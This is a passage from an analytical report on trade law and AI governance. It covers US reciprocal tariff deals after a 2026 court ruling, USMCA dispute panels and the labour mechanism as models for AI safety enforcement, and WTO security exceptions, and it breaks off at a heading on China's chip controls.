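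Trump replaced them with a 10 per cent tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. That law caps the rate at 15 per cent and the duration at 150 days unless Congress extends it. As CFR explains, a president also cannot use it to set different rates for different countries. This temporarily removed the basis for tying tariff relief to technology commitments, since the United States could not offer a lower rate only to the partners that made them.

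Indonesia shows how much the benefit changed. The United States had threatened a 32 per cent tariff and agreed to 19 per cent. On $10 billion of exports without a special exemption, the 13-point difference is worth

(0.32 − 0.19) × $10 billion = $1.3 billion a year

When every country pays 10 per cent, the same calculation gives zero:

(0.10 − 0.10) × $10 billion = $0

Indonesian exporters paid lower tariffs than their government had negotiated, but they would have paid the same without an agreement. Indonesia's many commitments had not changed, including its promise to remove tariffs on more than 99 per cent of American products.

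The United States soon began to set different tariffs for different countries again. Section 301 of the Trade Act lets it impose tariffs on individual countries after an investigation finds unfair practices. On 24 July 2026, as the uniform tariff expired, the United States introduced duties of 10 to 12.5 per cent on 60 economies for failing to ban imports made with forced labour, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia to continue engagement with US over forced labor tariffs, says PM* (2026). The rate is 10 per cent for Malaysia, Indonesia and Cambodia, and 12.5 per cent for Thailand, Vietnam, Singapore and the Philippines.

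DFDL's *US Indonesia Trade Deal*, an analysis by a law firm, attributes Indonesia's lower rate to the forced-labour commitment in its agreement. The advantage is much smaller than the one it negotiated:

| Period | Rate with the agreement | Rate without it | Value on $10 billion of exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 offer and threat | 19% | 32% | $1.3 billion a year |
| 24 February to 24 July 2026 | 10% | 10% | Nothing |
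| Since 24 July 2026 | 10% | 12.5% | $250 million a year |

In early December, the forced-labour duties still applied on top of ordinary customs duties. On 25 November, USTR (2026) found that manufacturing overcapacity in 14 economies was unreasonable and burdened American commerce. The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026) reports that USTR proposed general tariffs of 20 to 40 per cent, but capped them for countries with deals. The cap would be 18 per cent for Malaysia and Indonesia, and 15 per cent for Taiwan with ordinary duties included. The proposed tariffs cannot take effect before a public hearing on 25 January 2027.

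The proposal would make an agreement valuable again for countries still negotiating. Vietnam would face a tariff of 20 per cent with a deal and 35 per cent without one, a difference of $1.5 billion a year on $10 billion of exports. India's rates would be 17 and 25 per cent, a difference of $800 million on the same value of exports.

The ruling also weakened some of the penalties in the agreements. The Malaysian and Indonesian texts let the United States terminate the agreement and return to the tariff in a named executive order of April 2025 if the partner makes certain trade agreements with other countries. That order's tariffs are now unlawful. Taiwan's text refers only to "the applicable reciprocal tariff rate" without naming an order, which may give the United States more room to impose a tariff under another law.

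### Malaysia's reported withdrawal and the agreements that remain

Later events contradict a report that Malaysia cancelled its agreement after the ruling. WTO Center's *Malaysia is the first country to cancel the US tariff agreement* reported that Malaysia had withdrawn because the deal had lost its economic value, which is a plausible motive. But in July, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government would assess the agreement and consult members of parliament before deciding whether to ratify it, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). In November the United States still offered Malaysia a capped rate, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, called the proposed caps consistent with US trade agreements.

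Malaysia has signed the agreement but has therefore not brought it into force. The delay has several causes besides the lower benefit. Five opposition members of parliament have sued the prime minister and the government over the deal, and the government has asked the court to strike out the case, as The Star's *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal* (2026) reports.

Malaysia also had little to lose by waiting. Its trade with the US grew 10.1% in the first four months of 2026 without ratification, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026). This growth makes ratification look less urgent, but it doesn't show that the agreement is useless, because global demand for electronics could explain much of the rise.

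Indonesia was in a similar position after the July duties took effect. DFDL reports that the agreement had not entered into force and that parliament wanted a thorough review. The government said the US court ruling did not automatically undo the deal. Until both countries ratify the agreement, its clauses on export controls, source code and digital services do not bind them as treaty law.

All ten agreements require both sides to complete their domestic procedures before the agreements take effect. Thailand may become the eleventh partner. The White House's *Joint Statement on an Agreement Between the United States of America* (2026) records that Trump and Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, confirmed the outcome of their talks on 17 November 2026. The two sides still had to review the legal details and sign the full agreement, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Thailand sign statement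 to eliminate tariffs on U.S. exports* (2026). A Thai government spokesman stressed that the United States is Thailand's largest export market. That dependence gives Washington leverage even when courts strike down one of its tariffs.

### Labour, environmental and human-rights clauses

The reciprocal agreements are too new to show whether tariff benefits can change how a government behaves over many years. Older agreements with clauses on human rights, forests and labour offer better evidence.

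*Trading Human Rights* (Hafner-Burton, 2005) studied 177 states from 1972 to 2002. It distinguished trade agreements with "hard" human-rights standards, which make benefits conditional on compliance, from those with "soft" standards. Membership of a hard agreement was often followed by less government repression. Soft agreements and human-rights treaties without trade benefits did not systematically reduce repression.

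The effect of a strict clause is hard to measure because governments choose their agreements. A government that already plans to reform may be more willing to sign one, and its reforms may then be wrongly attributed to the clause. Gabriele Spilker and Tobias Böhmelt (2013) tested this in *The Impact of Preferential Trade Agreements on Governmental Repression Revisited* by matching states in agreements with hard standards to similar states outside them. They then found that the hard standards were unlikely to have any effect. The same problem would arise for AI if countries that already had strong AI safety institutes were the first to accept binding rules on testing.

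The evidence on forests is more encouraging. In *The Effectiveness of Environmental Provisions in Regional Trade Agreements*, Ryan Abman, Clark Lundberg and Michele Ruta (2021) used satellite data to track forest loss after agreements entered into force. Losses rose after agreements that had no specific protection for forests or biodiversity. In similar agreements, clauses providing such protection offset the entire increase. The effect was concentrated in tropical developing countries. Clauses can apparently work when they address a specific harm that outsiders can measure.

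Cambodia's clothing industry provides a closer parallel to tariff relief. Under a 1999 agreement, the United States could raise Cambodia's export quota by up to 14 per cent a year if factories improved working conditions. The International Labour Organization inspected the factories. *Combining Global and Local Forces* (2006), by Sandra Polaski, who had worked on the agreement as a US official, describes improvements in wages and working conditions. The quotas ended with the worldwide textile quota system at the end of 2004, but the inspections continued because the government and foreign clothing brands still found them useful. This single case, which has no comparison group, suggests that a reform can outlast its original reward if it creates something that people want to keep.

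The forced-labour clauses in the reciprocal agreements have not yet produced comparable results. Malaysia and Indonesia each promised to ban imports made with forced labour within two years of their agreement taking effect, and neither agreement has taken effect. Malaysiakini's *Forced labour* (2026) reports that Malaysia's human resources ministry knows what changes the commitment requires. So far, both countries have received lower tariffs in exchange for a promise. Unlike the Cambodian quota, the tariff cut does not grow as inspectors find better conditions.

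### Leverage, coercion and fragility

The agreements show that market access is a powerful incentive. Indonesia agreed to support a permanent ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, which it had long opposed. Malaysia accepted language on American export controls that it would have been unlikely to accept in a treaty about AI alone. Thailand kept negotiating after the Supreme Court ruling, and no evidence has emerged that Malaysia or Indonesia gave notice to leave. If the United States had asked partners to test frontier models or report serious AI incidents, some would probably have agreed.

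Much of this pressure was coercive, however. Malaysia's trade ministry defended the deal as a response to unilateral American tariffs and said it was not a conventional FTA, according to The Vibes' *Sovereignty and due process placed at the forefront* (2025). The United States had itself created the bad alternative to a deal, though supporters of linkage could reply that all bargaining depends on the alternatives and that Malaysia was free to refuse. A government that signs to avoid harm has less reason to support the policy afterwards than one that receives a new benefit, and its opponents can present every new regulation as a concession to a foreign power.

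The evidence better supports the objection that these agreements are fragile. A court removed the main benefit one day after Indonesia signed, and the tariffs that followed had a different legal basis and rates. Even a country that keeps its deal can face a new tariff threat over an unrelated issue. In January 2026, Trump threatened Britain with a 25 per cent tariff for not supporting the American purchase of Greenland, then dropped the threat five days later.

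Two older agreements gave their members somewhat better protection. The uniform tariff of February 2026 exempted Canadian and Mexican goods that complied with the USMCA, as well as clothing and textiles from members of a Central American FTA. No other trade agreement partner received an exemption, according to CFR. Congress had approved both agreements, whereas the reciprocal agreements give it no role. Approval by Congress makes a benefit harder for one president to withdraw, but it does not guarantee stability, since Canada and Mexico had also faced emergency tariffs.

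The partners' response to the ruling suggests that when an agreement's benefits shrink, governments delay before they withdraw. Malaysia and Indonesia stayed in their agreements in case tariffs rose again, which was sensible given what followed. A year's delay may do little harm in a tariff dispute, but AI oversight needs inspectors with secure jobs, steady budgets and access to developers. A government is unlikely to build that capacity for a reward that may disappear within months.

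Access to AI chips might be a steadier reward than a tariff cut, because American export controls rest on a different law from the one in the Supreme Court case and a country that wants to build data centres has a lasting interest in buying chips. The United States could offer more predictable licences in exchange for security checks and safety testing at those data centres. Withdrawing the licences would affect the activity that created the risk, whereas a tariff would mostly hurt exporters of clothing or furniture. The existing agreements leave this possibility almost unused. They include provisions on keeping chips from the wrong buyers but none on how permitted buyers use them. Conditions on chip exports would not restrain American developers, who can get chips without a foreign government's help.

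## Disputes under the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement: how trade rules are enforced

Under the reciprocal trade agreements, each government decides for itself whether its partner has broken a promise. The USMCA, which replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) on 1 July 2020, gives that decision to independent panels. In the Brookings collection *USMCA Forward 2026*, Anner, Appleton and colleagues (2026) count four completed panel disputes between governments in the agreement's first five years, compared with three in 25 years of NAFTA. A separate procedure for labour rights has produced more than thirty cases against individual workplaces in Mexico.

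### From complaint to penalty

Chapter 31 of the treaty, which Canadians call CUSMA, contains the procedure. Its text, in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, provides for these steps:

| Step | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | The complaining government names the measure it objects to, and the two sides talk in private | 75 days, after which it may request a panel |
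| Panel | The two sides choose five panellists | About 30 days |
| Report | The panel hears both sides and issues an initial report, then a final one | 150 days, then 30 more |
| Time to settle | The two sides try to agree on a remedy | 45 days |
| Suspension of concessions | The winner may withdraw trade benefits from the loser | Until they agree on a resolution |

If every step takes its full time, the winner can retaliate about eleven months after it first complained:

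75 + 30 + 150 + 30 + 45 = 330 days

A government facing a complaint cannot easily block a panel under the USMCA. Under NAFTA, it could do so by not helping to appoint the panel. Under Article 31.6 of the USMCA, the panel exists as soon as the complainant delivers its request, and if the other side refuses to take part, the complainant can fill the empty seats itself. When both sides take part, each chooses two panellists from among the other's citizens, so neither has an obvious advantage.

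Some of the rules would cause trouble in a dispute about AI. A panel may consult technical experts only if the disputing governments agree, so a government defending its own developer could block outside engineers from advising the panel. The panel may ask for documents and take a refusal into account, but it cannot search an office or a data centre. A government may challenge a measure that another has only proposed, before any harm occurs, but the chapter has no procedure for an emergency order during a case.

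The losing government also keeps considerable freedom after a ruling. The panel recommends a solution only if both sides ask for one. Even then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcing International Trade Obligations in USMCA*, the governments are not bound by it and may negotiate their own terms. The WTO's rules are slower but firmer on compliance. Article 21 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, the treaty that governs WTO disputes, requires prompt compliance but allows a reasonable period for it. If an arbitrator sets that period, the guideline is 15 months.

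### Why past damage goes unpaid

Article 31.19 of the USMCA allows the country that wins a dispute to suspend only benefits "of equivalent effect" to the breach, preferably in the same sector. If the losing country thinks the amount is manifestly excessive, it can have the panel reconvened. Article 22.4 of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding sets the same cap, requiring retaliation to be equivalent to the harm to the complainant's trade benefits.

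The penalty also applies only to the future. Suppose a breach costs the complainant H in lost trade each year and lasts T years, and retaliation becomes possible after D years. If H stays constant, then

Trade lost = H × T

Maximum retaliation = H × (T − D) if T is greater than D, and zero otherwise

A measure that breaches the agreement might cost another country's exporters $200 million a year, with retaliation possible after 18 months. A government that keeps the measure for four years would then cause $800 million of losses and face at most $500 million of retaliation. If it drops the measure after 18 months, it would cause $300 million of losses and face no retaliation. The exporters receive no money in either case, because retaliation usually consists of higher tariffs on the breaching country's goods.

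Several WTO articles together produce this result. Article 3.7 makes withdrawal of the offending measure the first objective, and Article 19.1 has panels recommend that the loser bring the measure into line with the rules. Under Article 22.8, retaliation must end once the loser has done so. None of these articles provides for damages. In January 2000, a WTO panel did require Australia to recover all of a A$30 million grant it had paid to a maker of car leather. Many governments objected, including some with no stake in the case, and later panels have not followed it. The USMCA lets the two sides agree on compensation, but the panel cannot order it.

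The cap is useful in ordinary trade because it stops a dispute over dairy products from growing into a trade war and lets a government keep a popular rule by accepting limited retaliation. But it makes little sense when the main harm is to people's safety, because trade losses may be a tiny part of the damage.

### The corn dispute

The dispute over Mexico's limits on genetically modified corn is the closest precedent for a trade dispute about AI safety, because the panel had to judge a precautionary rule about a technology whose risks were contested. A Mexican decree of 13 February 2023 banned genetically modified corn in dough and tortillas and required government agencies to gradually replace it in other food and in animal feed, with no fixed deadline. Mexico argued that its people eat far more corn than Americans do, so risk assessments made elsewhere did not settle whether genetically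 modified corn was safe for them. It also wanted to protect its native corn varieties and the Indigenous communities that grow them.

The United States requested formal consultations on 2 June 2023 and a panel on 17 August. In its final report, dated 20 December 2024, the panel upheld all seven American claims. It found that Mexico had not based the measures on international standards or on a proper risk assessment, and that they restricted trade more than necessary. Mexico had collected scientific studies that raised concerns, but the panel did not accept them as a risk assessment. The panel accepted that Mexico's concerns were genuine and suggested that Mexico pursue them through a proper assessment and talks with its partners.

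The Mexican government disagreed with the ruling but said it would respect it, and on 5 February 2025 it declared the measures without effect. In March it amended the constitution to ban the planting of genetically modified corn, but the amendment did not restrict imports. Pagan, a former deputy US trade representative, counts the case as a success for the procedure. The ruling may not be the only reason Mexico complied. On 1 February, Trump had ordered a 25 per cent tariff on Mexican goods, and two days later he suspended it for a month of talks, so Mexico had strong reasons that week to avoid another dispute with the United States.

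Complying also required little of Mexico, because most of the corn it imports from the United States is yellow corn for animal feed, which the ban on genetically modified corn in tortillas and dough did not cover. For the same reason, the United States might have had trouble proving large trade losses if Mexico had refused to comply.

The main lesson for AI regulators is that a government must assess the risk its measure addresses, though it does not have to prove that a product is dangerous before it acts. In the WTO's dispute over hormone-treated beef, the appeals judges accepted in 1998 that a government may rely on a minority view among qualified scientists. A regulator that banned a type of AI model after collecting worrying papers could lose, as Mexico did. It would have a much better defence if it had tested the models, described how they could cause harm and considered milder restrictions.

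The duty to assess risk in the corn case comes from a chapter on food safety and animal and plant health, so it would not apply to an AI law today. It would apply if governments adopted Meltzer's proposal for an AI version of the WTO's food safety rules. That could make it harder for governments to act early against a new kind of model, when evidence is scarce and most of it belongs to the developer.

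Article 5.7 of the WTO's food safety agreement offers a partial solution. When scientific evidence is insufficient, a government may adopt a provisional measure based on the information it has, as long as it seeks more evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. An AI version would need both this rule and a duty on developers to provide the missing evidence. Otherwise, a developer could defeat a restriction by keeping its test results secret.

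### The car dispute and the record of compliance

The United States lost the car dispute and did not comply with the ruling. The USMCA exempts a car from tariffs if enough of its value, normally 75 per cent, comes from North America. Core parts such as engines and transmissions must also meet a regional threshold. Mexico and Canada argued that once a core part qualifies, all of its value counts towards the car's total, while the United States wanted to subtract the value of the foreign materials inside the part.

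The difference can decide whether a car qualifies. Imagine a car worth $30,000 with $12,000 of qualifying core parts, of which $2,400 is foreign material. The car has another $11,000 of North American content. Under the Mexican and Canadian method, its regional share is

(12,000 + 11,000) ÷ 30,000 = 76.7 per cent

and it enters the United States free of tariffs. Under the American method, the share is

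(9,600 + 11,000) ÷ 30,000 = 68.7 per cent

and it does not.

Mexico requested consultations in August 2021, Canada joined the case, and the panel ruled for them on 14 December 2022. The United States could not appeal, because the agreement has no appeals procedure, but it kept its own method. The ruling gave Mexico and Canada the right to retaliate from late January 2023, but neither appears to have used it. According to a congressional study reported by Legis1, a news service that covers the US Congress, the dispute was still unresolved on 23 June 2026, three and a half years after the ruling.

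The other two disputes ended better for the complainants, at least at first:

| Dispute | Winner | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's dairy quotas | United States | Canada changed its rules. The United States challenged the new ones, and a second panel found that they complied |
| US tariffs on Canadian solar panels | Canada | The United States changed its measure |
| Mexico's limits on modified corn | United States | Mexico withdrew them |
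| US rules on the content of cars | Mexico and Canada | The United States has not complied |

Two contributors to Anner and colleagues disagree about this record. Barry Appleton, a trade law specialist at New York Law School, thinks that the panels work but that compliance remains "discretionary". He cites Canada's delays over dairy, although the second panel's ruling weakens that example. Pagan considers the procedure successful and thinks critics expect too much of it. She explains that the United States has long believed a sovereign country may decide what to do after losing a dispute. In her view, governments comply when their domestic politics allow it, whatever the treaty requires.

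Her explanation fits the cases well, but if it is right, binding rules on AI would probably be hard to enforce against the United States. The United States gave way over solar panels but not over cars, which matter much more to its economy. Its leading AI companies would probably be closer to cars in importance. Retaliation is also less useful to Mexico and Canada than it appears in the treaty, because a tariff raises prices for their own buyers and could provoke a larger response from the United States.

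### The Rapid Response Labor Mechanism

The USMCA's other enforcement procedure, the Rapid Response Labor Mechanism, targets individual workplaces to protect workers' rights to form unions and bargain collectively. Under the Chapter 31 annex between the United States and Mexico, either country can bring complaints, but a footnote allows complaints about American workplaces only where an enforced order of the US labour board already exists. In practice, the mechanism is used against Mexican employers. Canada has a similar arrangement with Mexico.

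A case often starts with a petition from workers or a union. An American government committee has 30 days to decide whether the evidence is credible. The United States can then ask Mexico to investigate, and Mexico has 45 days to review the case and try to fix any violation. If the two governments still disagree, a panel of three labour specialists can ask to inspect the site. Mexico may refuse, but the panel must take the refusal into account. If every stage takes its full time, a penalty can follow about four and a half months after the United States asks Mexico to investigate.

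The employer feels pressure much earlier. As soon as the United States requests the review, it may delay the final settlement of customs accounts for goods from that workplace, so importers do not know what they will owe. If a panel finds a violation, the United States may remove tariff preferences or impose penalties on the workplace's goods or services. After repeated violations, it may refuse the goods entry.

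Under Article 31-A.10, these penalties must be proportional to the severity of the violation. The usual cap does not apply, and there is no need to calculate lost trade. The penalties are still prospective, because the complainant must lift them once the employer has corrected the problem.

The first case began on 12 May 2021, when the United States asked Mexico to review a General Motors plant in Silao after reports that the existing union had destroyed ballots in a vote on the workers' contract. The governments agreed on a plan in July. Workers rejected the contract in a new vote in August and elected an independent union in February 2022. Cases that reach a panel can take longer and fail. The United States requested the first panel over a complaint about the San Martín mine. Eight months later, in April 2024, the panel decided that it had no jurisdiction.

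By December 2025, the mechanism had produced more than thirty cases, mostly in the car industry, and some dismissed workers had got their jobs back. Mark Anner, a labour scholar at Rutgers University, counts ten cases that led workers to organise independently. He concludes that the mechanism has clearly helped some Mexican workers but needs reform to reach many more.

It has a large advantage over older procedures. Anner compares it with a case against Guatemala under the United States' trade agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic. Unions filed a petition in April 2008, and a panel rejected the case in June 2017 because Guatemala's failure to enforce its labour laws had not been shown to affect trade in the way the treaty required. The USMCA's negotiators changed this rule for ordinary labour disputes between governments, so a panel now presumes that a failure to enforce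 labour law affects trade unless the accused government proves otherwise (Congressional Research Service, 2026). An AI safety clause would need a similar presumption, since a government may neglect safety for years before anyone can identify an effect on trade.

### A version for AI developers and data centres

The labour mechanism is the most promising model in the USMCA for governing AI. It covers workplaces that supply services, and the United States has used it against a Mexican call centre. A data centre or AI company in Mexico could therefore face a complaint today, though only about its workers' union rights.

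An AI version could use the same steps. If a government had good reason to believe a developer was ignoring required safety tests, it could ask the developer's home country to investigate within 45 days. Technical inspectors could then examine the company's records and computers. If they confirmed the violation, the complaining government could fine the company or restrict its services until it passed the tests. Other companies from the same country would keep their market access.

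Several differences would make this harder than inspecting a car factory:

- **The underlying rules.** The labour mechanism relies on established international labour standards and a Mexican labour reform of 2019. Governments have no equally settled rules for testing frontier models.
- **Evidence.** Workers know whether their employer has threatened them, and inspectors can watch a union vote. AI inspectors would need specialist staff and access to code, which source-code clauses such as Article 19.16 can restrict.
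- **Location.** A company cannot quickly move a car factory, but it can move a model to another data centre. The AI rule would have to follow the developer. The labour mechanism has a limited version of this, since it counts earlier violations at other workplaces under the same owner that make similar products.
- **Leverage.** Mexican car plants depend on American buyers. Most leading AI developers are American and could survive the loss of the Mexican or Canadian market.

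Mexico and Canada's lack of leverage is the hardest of these obstacles to overcome. The United States accepted the labour mechanism largely because it would apply to Mexico. Mexico and Canada would have to persuade the United States to accept foreign inspections of its most valuable companies, and they have little to offer in return.

Data centres outside the United States look more suitable, because many depend on American chips and the American government could restrict a single operator that lacked proper security. Inspectors could check physical facts, such as how many chips are on the site and who controls access to them. These checks would help stop theft and illegal resale of chips, though they would reveal less about whether the models running there are safe.

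### No ruling yet on AI or digital trade

None of the four completed disputes concerned the USMCA's digital trade chapter. No government appears to have brought a dispute over an AI article in any trade or digital economy agreement to a panel either, most likely because these articles are vaguely worded.

Article 31.2 lists several subjects, including services and intellectual property, on which a government may complain that a partner's measure has deprived it of an expected benefit, even if the measure breaks no rule. The list does not include digital trade, so a complaint about that chapter requires a breach.

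The dispute over Canada's digital services tax came closest to producing a USMCA ruling on technology policy. The tax fell mainly on large American companies. In August 2024 the United States requested consultations under the services and investment chapters, but it never asked for a panel. Ten months later, Canada had still not agreed to repeal the tax. On 27 June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over it, and two days later Canada announced the repeal. No panel ever ruled on whether the tax was lawful under the agreement.

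An older WTO case shows that trade judges can rule on disputes over online services, and that a small country may gain little from winning. Antigua and Barbuda complained in 2003 about American restrictions on internet gambling and won the main part of its case in 2005. The United States did not comply. In 2007, arbitrators allowed Antigua to suspend obligations worth $21 million a year, mainly by withdrawing protection from American copyrights and other intellectual property. Antigua had asked for $3.4 billion, and the smaller sum was too little to make the United States open its gambling market.

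### The joint review of 2026

The USMCA's dispute panels will last only as long as the agreement, which will expire in 2036 unless all three governments extend it. The agreement also required them to hold a joint review after six years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review*, Robert Lighthizer, who negotiated the agreement as US Trade Representative, argued that such reviews give Congress more oversight than it has over trade agreements without an end date.

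The three governments held the joint review online on 1 July 2026. The United States refused to renew the USMCA because it wanted to address the agreement's "shortcomings" and American trade deficits, according to USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026). The agreement stays in force, with a review every year. Greenberg Traurig's *USMCA Joint Review Triggers Annual Reviews* (2026) lists dispute settlement among the parts that have not changed.

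When the review took place, the United States was preparing for a third round of talks with Mexico but had not begun detailed negotiations on a text with Canada, according to White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026). In November, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, described his country's talks with Washington as "two steps forward, one step back" (Percival, *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*, 2026). On 3 December, EconoTimes' *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20* (2026) reported that the three countries could reach an interim agreement at the coming G20 summit, though technical work might still follow.

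The agreement has not protected its members from new tariffs. The United States taxes about $20 billion of Canadian goods at 50 per cent, according to *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (Mendoza, 2026). A member can also withdraw from the agreement with only six months' notice.

Appleton fears that repeated reviews will undermine the panels even if no country withdraws from the agreement. A government that has lost a case may delay compliance so that it has something to offer in the next negotiation. The car dispute could be settled through such bargaining, since Pagan expects the review to deal with it. Governments could bargain over an AI safety duty in the USMCA in the same way. The United States could offer to test its models more carefully in return for better access to Canada's dairy market, and a later government could reverse the exchange.

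Appleton proposes keeping pending disputes out of the reviews and extending the agreement automatically unless all three governments decide to end it. He also wants binding panel reports, automatic compliance checks and fixed deadlines. These changes would help with ordinary trade rules, but they would not give Canada or Mexico enough economic power to force the United States to change its AI policy.

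### The WTO's missing appeals body

Governments can sometimes choose between a USMCA panel and the WTO when the same complaint arises under both. But the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panel rulings, has had too few members to take a new case since December 2019 because the United States blocked appointments. American officials complained that the body's judges had created obligations that governments never negotiated.

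A government that loses before a WTO panel can now stop the case by appealing, which trade lawyers call an appeal "into the void". WTO members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate without an adopted report. Indonesia appealed in December 2022 after losing a case that the EU had brought over Indonesia's export ban on nickel ore.

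A group of WTO members, including the EU, China, Japan, Canada and Mexico, has agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. The United States and India have not joined. If China challenged an EU rule on AI products, the two could therefore get a final decision, while a similar case between China and the United States could remain unresolved for years. The EU also changed its law in 2021 so that it can retaliate when an opponent blocks a case by appealing.

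The breakdown makes FTA panels more valuable, but it also removes a fallback for digital economy agreements without strong dispute settlement of their own. USMCA avoids the problem by not allowing appeals, which saves time but means nobody can correct a panel's mistake. That would be a real drawback in the first dispute about AI, when the panellists would have no earlier decisions to follow.

These weaknesses bear on the proposal in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* to learn from WTO dispute settlement. The paper comes from a programme that Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge lead for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. It would open the procedure for AI disputes to companies, researchers and the public as well as governments, whereas the WTO admits only governments.

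Some features of the WTO are worth copying. A government cannot refuse to appear before a panel, and before 2019 it could not block a final ruling on its own. Governments have brought more than 600 complaints since 1995, which suggests they found the system useful. But the Appellate Body's collapse shows that one powerful member can disable a court if appointments require everyone's consent. An AI tribunal would need a way to fill vacancies even when one member objects, and the United States and China might not join a tribunal with that rule.

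The WTO's penalties are a poorer model because they compensate for lost trade one year at a time, while AI governance must often prevent harm that no tariff can repair. For emergencies, the proposal instead takes the World Health Organization's emergency committees as its example. It suggests that governments prepare to act together to halt the deployment of a model, suspend risky experiments and freeze funds.

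## Weaponised AI: security exceptions and the EU's clause on weapons of mass destruction

Nearly every trade agreement lets a government depart from its trade duties to protect its essential security interests. This security exception exempts most military uses of AI from trade rules, so trade law does little to stop a government from weaponising AI. The exception also leaves governments fairly free to restrict exports of the chips and software that an adversary could use to build AI weapons.

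### The security exception and its newer versions

Most versions follow Article XXI of GATT, which dates from 1947. Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025), in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, reproduce it alongside several later ones. Under Article XXI, a government may withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. It may also take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect those interests, as long as one of three conditions holds:

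- the action relates to nuclear materials;
- the action relates to traffic in arms, or to traffic in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment;
- the government acts "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

A last paragraph protects action that a government takes under the United Nations Charter, such as carrying out sanctions ordered by the Security Council.

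GATS has a similar exception for services that provision a military establishment, but it doesn't mention traffic in arms. A government could use this exception to stop a cloud company from training models for a foreign army. If the government wanted to block a public chatbot because criminals used it to write malware, it would have to show that there was a war or an emergency, or rely on the general exceptions for public order.

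Newer agreements have changed the list of conditions or dropped it:

| Agreement | Conditions | Relevance to AI |
|---|---|---|
| EU–Canada trade agreement (2016) | The same three | Covers services and technology as well as goods, and supplies to security agencies as well as armies |
| USMCA (2018) | None | The government decides what its security requires |
| DEPA (2020) | None | The same as the USMCA |
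| Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (2020) | The same three, plus national emergencies and the protection of critical public infrastructure | Could cover defences against cyberattacks on power, water and communications |

An exception is self-judging if the government that invokes it decides whether it applies. The USMCA and DEPA versions are nearly self-judging, because they give a panel no list of conditions to check. A panel could still ask whether the government was acting in good faith, but would have little basis for going further. A USMCA government with a secret programme for AI cyberattacks could refuse to answer its partners' questions about it and would probably win any dispute over the refusal.

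### Russia's transit restrictions and the American steel tariffs

For seventy years governments mostly avoided litigating the security exception. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) recounts an early attempt in 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained about American export controls. The United States said it was restricting goods that added to "military potential". Czechoslovakia replied that practically anything could add to a country's potential for war. The other GATT members rejected the complaint with little explanation. Czechoslovakia's objection now applies to AI chips, which can run software for a hospital or a weapons laboratory.

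The first panel to interpret the exception ruled in 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. After the conflict between Russia and Ukraine began in 2014, Russia made Ukrainian road and rail freight bound for Kazakhstan detour through Belarus and stopped some goods from crossing its territory at all. Russia argued that it alone could decide whether the exception applied, and the United States largely agreed. The panel disagreed with both. It wrote that invoking the exception was not "an incantation that shields a challenged measure from all scrutiny", and it divided the decision between governments and panels:

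1. The panel decides whether one of the listed conditions holds, as a matter of fact.
2. The government defines its own essential security interests, but must do so in good faith. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more precisely it must describe them.
3. The panel checks whether the measure has a plausible connection to those interests.
4. If it does, the government decides whether the measure is necessary.

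Russia passed this test. The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state, and the United Nations General Assembly had already recognised the situation in Ukraine as involving armed conflict. The panel treated responsibility for the conflict as irrelevant. A state that starts a war can therefore use the exception as easily as its victim, which seriously weakens any attempt to restrain weaponised AI through trade law.

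The third step does have some force. In 2020, another panel examined Saudi Arabia's treatment of a Qatari broadcaster after the two countries cut off relations. It accepted measures that kept the broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, since Saudi Arabia was ending all contact with Qataris. It did not accept Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate channel that also stole programmes from European football leagues, because prosecution would not have required contact with Qatar.

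The United States lost its own cases in December 2022. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had challenged its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium, which it had justified on national security grounds. According to Jaffe, the panels found that the United States had not proved an emergency in international relations, and that a general wish to secure metal for the armed forces and critical infrastructure was not enough. Later that month, a panel rejected an American rule that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China". The panel described an emergency as a "breakdown or near-breakdown" in relations, and found that American concerns about human rights in Hong Kong did not amount to one.

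USTR (2022) rejected the steel rulings on the day they appeared, repeating that WTO panels cannot review national security issues and that the United States had held this view for over 70 years. In *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*, Johnson called this a "self-serving reinterpretation of history", because the United States had helped to draft the exception. The drafting record mostly supports Johnson. In 1947 an American delegate told the other negotiators that the exception must not be broad enough to protect "measures which really have a commercial purpose".

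*United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232* explains that the United States then appealed to the vacant Appellate Body, putting the cases on hold indefinitely and keeping the tariffs in place.

In March 2026 the United States also proposed that WTO members adopt an official interpretation under which each government decides whether the security exception applies and a panel simply notes that the government has invoked it. An American paper from December 2024 had offered something in return by allowing a country harmed by a security measure to bring a "non-violation" complaint, which asks for compensation for a lost trade benefit without claiming that anyone broke a rule. According to *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), it was unclear whether the Trump administration still supported that part. Taken alone, the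 2026 text would let a government protect an ordinary industry by using the word "security", without the 2024 version's provision for compensation.

### China's complaint about chip controls

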